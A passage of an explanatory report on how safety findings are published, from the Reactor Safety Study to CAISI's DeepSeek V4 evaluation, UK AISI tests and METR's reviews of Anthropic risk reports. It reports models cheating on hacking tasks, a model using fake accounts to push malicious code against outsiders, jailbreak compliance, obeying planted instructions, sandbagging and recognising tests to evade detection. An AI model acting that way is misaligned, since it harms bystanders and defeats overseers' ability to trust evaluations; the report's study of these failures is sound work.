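- send the Lewis report and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study
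- stop distributing the summary without both documents attached
- find out which past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

This correction was much more thorough than EPA's on fracking because it reached the people who had read the original claim, but some of the public still misunderstood it. A few days later, the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, reported that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded. That was fair, but a viewer could easily have concluded that reactors were more dangerous than the study had claimed, which the Lewis group had not found. The electricity industry's research institute argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of four at most.

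### Why the method outlived the headline

The method was nearly abandoned along with the summary. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock, quotes a senior official who recalled that the withdrawal "had a chilling effect on the staff". The commissioners had endorsed wider use of the method in the same statement that announced the withdrawal, but engineers were now wary of it.

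Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators had made a small loss of cooling water worse, and the study had identified both small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. The official investigations called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered risk assessment important for licensing reviews, new designs and research priorities.

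The method also survived because it can rank dangers even when its estimates are rough. Suppose engineers estimate that small leaks cause 60 meltdowns in every million years of operation, power failures cause 30 and large pipe breaks cause 10. If all three estimates are ten times too low, the real total is 1,000 instead of 100, and any comparison with lightning is off by a factor of ten. But small leaks are still the biggest problem, so an inspector should start there. The ranking would fail only if some estimates were much further off than others, as they can be when shared causes are involved. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method to decide which dangers to work on first.

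The headline was justified only if the total was right or at least had a realistic margin of error. Its broad message may have been correct, because even if the nuclear figure had been 100 times too low, other accidents would still have been 100 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. But nobody could show that the error was smaller than that, and the summary was far more confident than the calculations justified.

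The NRC handled the next big study differently. It published a draft for comment in 1987, substantially changed both the analysis and the report in response, and issued a second draft in 1989, which went through two separate peer reviews.

Engineers and regulators came to trust the method again within a few years because they could test it against new accidents and better data, which the public could not do. Wellock notes that support for nuclear power declined throughout the 1970s, both before and after the NRC withdrew its endorsement. Three Mile Island followed so soon after the withdrawal that no poll could separate the public's reactions to the two events.

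### Why nobody knows what an early release costs

Nobody seems to have measured how much long-term trust an agency loses by releasing a finding before review. The Reactor Safety Study doesn't provide an estimate, because its team published an open draft and invited comments more than a year before the final report. The study lost trust because its summary was overconfident and its team dismissed good criticism, both of which can happen after any kind of review.

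Politics makes it especially hard to isolate how much trust agencies lose by releasing findings before peer review. Agencies tend to release findings early when political leaders want a result quickly, as with the 2025 climate report, and the same leaders are usually changing other things that affect trust, such as budgets, staff and vaccine advice. People also hear about the missing review mainly from politicians and commentators they already agree with. When a Democrat's trust in the CDC falls, it may be because of an unreviewed report, the health secretary or the president, and most survey respondents could not say how much each one mattered.

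Ordinary polls are also too small to detect a small drop in trust. Suppose one unreviewed report lowers public trust in an agency from 50% to 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a pollster would need to interview nearly 10,000 people before the release and as many again afterwards. Gallup puts its question about the CDC to about 600 people, with a new sample each time.

An experiment could better estimate the effect on trust because it would leave out politics. Researchers could show several thousand people the same finding from an invented agency, tell half of them that nobody had reviewed it, and later tell everyone that it was wrong. A month later, they could ask the same people whether they would believe the agency's next warning. The results would still be a poor guide to trust in a real agency with political opponents.

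Officials can sometimes decide without knowing how much credibility they would lose by withdrawing a warning. In the eye drop example, the agency should publish early unless that loss would be worth more than $228 million, over ten times the figure assumed. In the tyre example, at a 70% chance, the schools' wasted money is reason enough to wait. The loss of credibility matters most for doubtful warnings about minor risks. In the example with a 30% chance of being right and a cheap precaution, releasing without a label makes sense only if the loss is below about $16 million, and no agency could tell whether it would be.

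## How government tests of AI models are published

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more than three years to withdraw its support for the summary of the Reactor Safety Study. Officials who test AI models have much less time to correct a mistake, because a developer may replace a model within months. In the US, CAISI does this testing. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and published the results on 1 May. Within six weeks, White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing such reports.

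### Nine benchmarks in five domains

The main finding of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* was that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months", where the frontier means the best US models. CAISI compared V4 with three of those models on nine benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring. The table shows the results for two of the three. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, which produces the shares in the third column.

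| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges) | 20% | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 10% | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 10% | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level problems) | 10% | 79% | 74% | 74% |
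| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (puzzles) | 20% | 79% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| | Overall score | | 1260 | 749 | 800 |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out benchmarks, so developers should not have been able to train on them. CAISI called both uncontaminated, although it also explained that the ARC-AGI-2 set is "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen its tasks. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contests but fell far behind on the two held-out tests. V4 could have learned the answers to public questions, or PortBench may simply be harder, since GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar overall ability, also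 scored above 90% on two of the three contests and only 41% on PortBench.

The size of V4's deficit depends a good deal on the weights. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 14.6 percentage points if every benchmark counts equally, and by 20 points if every domain does. Weighting by domain, as CAISI did, gives half the total weight to the three tests on which V4 trailed by the most (hacking, PortBench and the ARC puzzles). CAISI had a sensible reason for this, since three similar mathematics contests would otherwise make up a third of the result, but a reader who cares mostly about scientific work might reasonably choose different weights.

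### Where "8 months" came from

To turn the scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from exam statistics called item response theory. Given a table of right and wrong answers, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treated the AI models as students and the tasks as questions, and it used the simplest version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so one model's odds are the same multiple of another's on every task.

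CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving a given task (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on one that V4 solves one time in ten.

The percentages in the table suggest smaller gaps. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are only about 4.5 times V4's. Its odds can be 12.5 times V4's on each task and still only 4.5 times overall, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, if V4 solved 90% of the easy half of a test and 10% of the hard half, it would score 50% overall. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the easy half and 58% of the hard half, or about 79% overall,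 which is only 3.7 times V4's overall odds.

To convert score gaps into months, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It plotted models' scores against their release dates and fitted one straight line through the best US models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, and this comparison serves as a check on the estimate.

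CAISI put the margin of error on V4's score at 28 points either way. If the best US score rose from about 800 to 1260 over those eight months, or about 58 points a month, the margin equals about half a month of progress. But the margin covers chance variation within the chosen tests, not the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Using those benchmarks instead would cut V4's estimated lag from eight months to about two, a change about 12 times the stated margin.

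### Objections to the method

One worry is that CAISI, an American agency, picked the tests that made DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, look worst. CAISI answered that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and had not selected benchmarks by their results. Pre-commitment is the right safeguard, but CAISI did not point to a dated public record of it, so outsiders have to take its word. One of its charts also weakens its answer, because it shows the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen next to only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged.

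Five of the nine tests were also missing from the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published five months earlier about another Chinese model. CAISI had good reason to replace some of the old tests. All seven models in that evaluation scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, so it hardly distinguished them. But an agency that often updates its tests needs to announce each new set before it sees any scores.

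A second worry is that testers may run a rival's model badly. To rule out configuration errors, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. But GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so this check is weaker evidence for the software and hacking tasks, where a model works in many steps and its score depends on the tools and budget it gets. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for this reason. It gave all the models the same budgets, so the ranking may still be fair.

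CAISI's statistical methods are also open to question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were built for human exams, while AI benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may fall into clusters. With at most 35 models, CAISI had little data on how hard any one task was. Using the simplest formula partly addresses this, because it has the fewest numbers to estimate, but that formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

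A reviewer would probably have noticed two details. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used the statistical model to fill in the rest, so the 32% score in that domain, which has a fifth of the weight, is partly an estimate. PortBench also awards partial credit, while the formula requires each answer to be right or wrong, and CAISI did not explain how it reconciled the two.

CAISI found V4 "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability", but it compared V4's cost with that of only one model, GPT-5.4 mini. It had excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which developers bill, which left only that model. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because of its scoring and the ARC puzzles because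 the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems.

Filtering by price per token can exclude models that are cheaper overall. A model that costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens would do the same job for two-thirds of the price. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, although customers pay for failed attempts too.

CAISI promised "a more in-depth writeup of the methodology in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, seven months later. The nearest substitute is a NIST report from February (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) on using a related family of statistical models to estimate task difficulty and score uncertainty. It can help a specialist follow the approach, but it came out before the V4 evaluation, so readers cannot use it to settle the questions about partial credit or missing hacking tasks.

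CAISI did not mention any outside review of the V4 report. Specialists can check much of it because they can download the model and rerun the public tests, but they cannot rerun PortBench. NIST also updated the web page the day after publication without listing the changes, as it had with two earlier reports on Chinese models. The edits may have been trivial, but readers of CAISI's reports had no equivalent of the errata list HHS published for its report on gender dysphoria.

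### The 2025 report and the Commerce Secretary

When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's announcement included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's interpretation of the results. In the announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said the evaluation showed clearly that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

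CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models and four US ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the results support Lutnick. The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. In simulations, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the US models to obey planted malicious instructions.

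"Far behind" was wrong in other areas. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek's best model scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. Benchmark scores also can't establish that buying foreign software is shortsighted, since that depends on prices, alternatives and how much a buyer trusts each government. The Commerce Department's most quotable claim had the weakest evidence, as was the case with EPA's news release on fracking.

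The White House also influenced which models CAISI reported on. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and all three reports described here are on Chinese models. The reports cover how DeepSeek handled malicious requests but do not compare each new American model with the one before it.

The V4 report of May 2026 was much more sober and carried no statement from a minister. In 2025 CAISI had reported that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Seven months later it reported that DeepSeek was cheaper on most tests, which fit poorly with Lutnick's account. Publishing that result suggests that CAISI was not only producing publicity.

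### How publication stopped

By then CAISI had completed some 40 evaluations, but it had not published them all. Much of its work was testing American models before their release, which developers allowed voluntarily.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three must consult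 several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It ruled out compulsory licensing and did not tell CAISI to stop publishing anything. The classified process covers cyber capabilities, one of the five domains in the V4 report.

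The instruction to stop came separately, and the public learned of it from the press. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to halt its public model assessments while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times carried the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI would go on testing models internally. The Journal also reported that officials had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort", but did not confirm or explain the halt.

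The sources described a struggle over who should test AI models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security considerations to count for more, while some officials were upset that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and had called for strengthening it the week before, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

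There are good reasons to keep some test details secret. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help criminals choose their tools, and publishing secret test questions would make the questions useless. The Peer Review Bulletin exempts some national security information for similar reasons. But these reasons are weak for a report like the one on V4, which gave overall percentages for a model that any attacker could already download and try.

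In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. His office released the letter on 30 June as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

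Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order does let the director decide which models are covered, but it requires the agencies to share assessments "as appropriate" without saying who decides what is appropriate.

The halt mattered almost at once, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. CAISI seems to have tested the models days before the controls took effect, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its results apparently had little influence. Customers lost access to a product on security grounds, and outsiders had no official assessment to help them judge whether imposing or lifting the controls was justified.

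### Guidance without results

CAISI had also lost two leaders by then. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

The 60-day period set by the order ended at the start of August. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. So the public could see neither the test results nor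 the rules for choosing which models to test.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the centre, now called CAISSI, was still not publishing them and still had no permanent director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right about the money, but an office that reports to the White House will find it harder to publish results the White House dislikes.

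CAISSI and the rest of NIST went on publishing advice about how to test models.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or tests, written with the NSA and CISA | Final, voluntary |
| 9 November | A classification of attacks on AI systems, from NIST's cybersecurity programme | Draft, comments until 18 December |
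| 24 November | Guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) | Draft, comments until 22 February |

("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a presidential order now requires federal agencies to use instead of AI.) These documents explain to other people how to run a good test, and NIST published the two November ones as drafts open to criticism. If the uplift guidance is good, a company or a university could use it to run a test that readers trust, but a hospital could not learn from it whether a particular model is safe to use. The last of the ten incident practices is for organisations to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CAISSI could not easily do the same with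 its own evaluations.

Some results reached the public through a partner. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, and said it had run about 30 leading models on it. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A company can therefore publish scores from a benchmark developed with the government while the government's own testers publish none. Readers have to judge those scores as the work of a firm that sells evaluation services.

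### What the British institute publishes

The AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is part of a British government department. Its budget is six to eight times CAISI's $10 million, based on differing figures from Transformer and AP. Like CAISI, it has no direct power to regulate developers, but it publishes much more.

In July 2026 AISI published how often five named American models cheated on hacking tasks by breaking the rules or going outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates and the number of runs, about 475 per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Because AISI reported the number of runs, readers can work out that the difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance, while the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not. CAISI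 never published a comparison like this for American models alone.

AISI also tends to publish its methods and their weaknesses together. In a November 2025 post on Anthropic's models, AISI warned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that only engages in sabotage when it is confident of succeeding, and it linked to a full case study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the methods, followed in April 2026. It lists its authors, whereas CAISI's reports on the Chinese models listed none. Both bodies released their findings without waiting for a journal.

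AISI's openness was more severely tested that July, when models in one of its hacking exercises took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI and Anthropic, which had developed the model responsible for the worst case, then published a series of documents.

| Date in 2026 | Publisher | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | AISI | A report on the incident and its immediate response |
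| 4 August | Anthropic | A statement that it would investigate |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A study of four similar incidents in other tests, with a promise to examine AISI's as well |
| 23 October | AISI | A blog post and a technical report by six named researchers |
| 23 October | Anthropic | Its own assessment of the AISI incident |

The first report appeared a week after the date in the incident's reference number, 28 July. In it, AISI admitted its own mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, it had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution. And it had not thought it necessary to tell the models not to deceive outsiders. Publishing such mistakes invites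 people to doubt an evaluator's other results, but it also gives them the information they need to decide which results to doubt, such as those from other tasks with the same faults.

The October documents gave more detail. In a post for general readers, AISI (2026) described the changes it had made to its testing environment and linked to Anthropic's analysis. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), covers the experiments AISI ran in simulated copies of the original test. It advises other evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model appears to believe that the situation is not real. Any body that left such cases out of its published scores would make a model look safer.

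Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day as AISI's account. One news report called the two publications a joint review, but AISI and Anthropic had carried out separate analyses. Anthropic did not dispute the central facts, and confirmed that its model had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had done better when the testers replayed the scenario because training had improved or because the models were better at recognising a test.

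Neither side was an impartial reviewer of the other, since the developer has an obvious interest in the first explanation and a government tester whose exercise went wrong has interests of its own. But both had access to much of the same evidence and both published, so outside specialists can see exactly where they disagree and design an experiment to settle it. CAISI's dispute with DeepSeek over benchmarks never got that far in public. DeepSeek put forward its figures first and CAISI answered them in May, but CAISI never published the method paper it had promised.

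AISI can only publish results for models it tests, and developers choose whether to submit them. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The release came about five weeks after AISI's first report on the incident. The timing doesn't show that the report was the reason, and Anthropic later published its analysis of the incident in October. But because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, it has some reason to worry about how they will react to what it publishes.

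## How developers' own assessments are checked

Government testers see only the models they can access, so most of what the public knows about a new model's risks comes from the company that built it. Developers publish this information mainly in system cards, each released with one model, and in risk reports. A risk report covers a developer's models as a group, including any that only its own staff use, and reaches a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Risk reports are the closest company equivalent to an official assessment.

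### From internal tests to a published claim

A developer's staff test a model during training and again shortly before release. They may also give outside testers access to a near-final version, often for only days or weeks. The company then decides which results go into the system card and how to summarise the outside testers' findings.

According to the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

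Risk reports are newer than system cards. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties the company might later take on. They put the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review.

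Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July and dealt with misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that themselves, which is a good reason to want companies to write these reports even when nobody checks them.

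The argument in the misalignment section is a chain of eight claims. Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful aim nobody has found, a 10% chance that it could act on that aim covertly, and a 20% chance that the company's monitoring would then fail to stop it. The chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1%. If the next model is much better at acting covertly, and the 10% rises to 60%, the risk becomes 0.6%. A model that skilled might also evade the monitoring half the time, which would raise the risk to 1.5%. A reviewer who agrees that today's risk is low therefore needs to say which of the three numbers is keeping it low.

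### Who controls the outside testers' text

Outside testers usually work under an agreement with the developer, which may let the company delay, cut or block what they write. The terms varied a lot in 2026, even for METR.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders could see | Could the company block publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Non-public information from each company | No, but a company could drop out without METR announcing it | Allowed; METR said where they mattered |
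| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff | The public got only an agreed summary of a 61-page report | Allowed; the reviewers could not disclose them |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal version of the risk report | Yes | Allowed; Anthropic made none |
| Anthropic's first tier, from October | Enough for a narrow investigation | Yes | Covered by the approval requirement |
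| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No | Allowed; reviewers can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier | Roughly what its own risk staff see | No | Narrow categories; reviewers can challenge them publicly |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of the four-company pilot. The right to drop out silently can bias the results as much as a veto, because a company with bad results has the most reason to use it. METR named all four participants, so readers know which companies stayed.

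Anthropic announced its three tiers in mid-October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carried a Reuters report, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

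Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but that the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR could lose that access if it published a harsh review, but its reviews of Anthropic have still been fairly harsh.

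### METR's October 2026 review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the chain of claims in the August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check its facts against the company's records. After Anthropic commented, they changed some wording and improved one part of their method, but did not change their conclusions.

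METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Its agreement may therefore not apply to Anthropic's next model, which will probably be more capable.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. The second criticism is more serious, because readers learn very little from a "low" rating if the company would give it to both a safe model and a dangerous one.

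Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review, but it had already cut material from the public version of its own report. The internal version contained examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If those examples raised a reader's estimate of monitoring failure from 20% to 40%, the estimated risk would double, but only people who had seen the internal version would know. Outsiders learned of the difference between the two versions, and its direction, because METR was allowed to disclose it.

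In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected that the sample was small and the questions crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. The National Academies committee that reviewed the fluoride draft likewise found a conclusion unsupported without calling it wrong.

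### What the redactions hid about research speed

Redaction changed the message of the August report's section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was much less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

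The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

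Anthropic used its right to redact heavily in a longer METR report, published the same day, on the speed of Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the redactions included some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk.

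Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If faster progress is dangerous, publishing what speeds it up is dangerous too. But Anthropic also profits from keeping those details secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety or profit decided a particular cut.

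In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing more evidence about AI risk. She is concerned that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so evaluators have no agreed standard to apply. Readers can rely on an auditor's certification of a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to count money. A signed risk report gives them only the signers' judgment, and other specialists need the evidence to find out whether they would judge it the same way.

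### Tests that a model can recognise

In July 2026 Alexa Pan analysed whether the alignment tests that developers run before a release would detect a misaligned model. Much depends on whether the model can tell it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, for instance so that its developers watch it less closely.

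For example, suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the situations it believes are real, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. If testers run 400 scenarios and the model recognises none of them, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.98^400, or about 0.03%. If it recognises 95% of them, only 20 seem real to it, and the chance rises to 0.98^20, or about 67%. If no failures occurred, the system card would report the same result in both cases, 400 scenarios with no failures.

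Adding more scenarios of the same kind would help only slowly. Testers in the second case would need about 4,500 scenarios to cut the chance of a clean record to 1%. Making the tests more realistic would help more. Anthropic is working on this, but it admits that its ways of measuring whether a model has noticed a test are imperfect. An outside reviewer who reads only the finished report has the same problem, because the results look the same whether or not the model noticed the test.

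### How *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek-R1

Unlike METR, a journal's reviewers have an editor who can reject the paper. But *Nature*'s editors could not block R1 itself, which DeepSeek had released eight months before the reviewed paper appeared.

The reviewers worried that R1 might have seen benchmark questions during training, according to the journal's editorial. DeepSeek explained how it had tried to keep such questions out, and added results from tests that others published after R1's release. These results addressed the concern well, because R1 could not have memorised questions that did not exist when it was trained. The reviewers also thought the paper included too little about safety, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of R1, which anyone can download. DeepSeek added a section on its safety tests and compared R1 with rival models.

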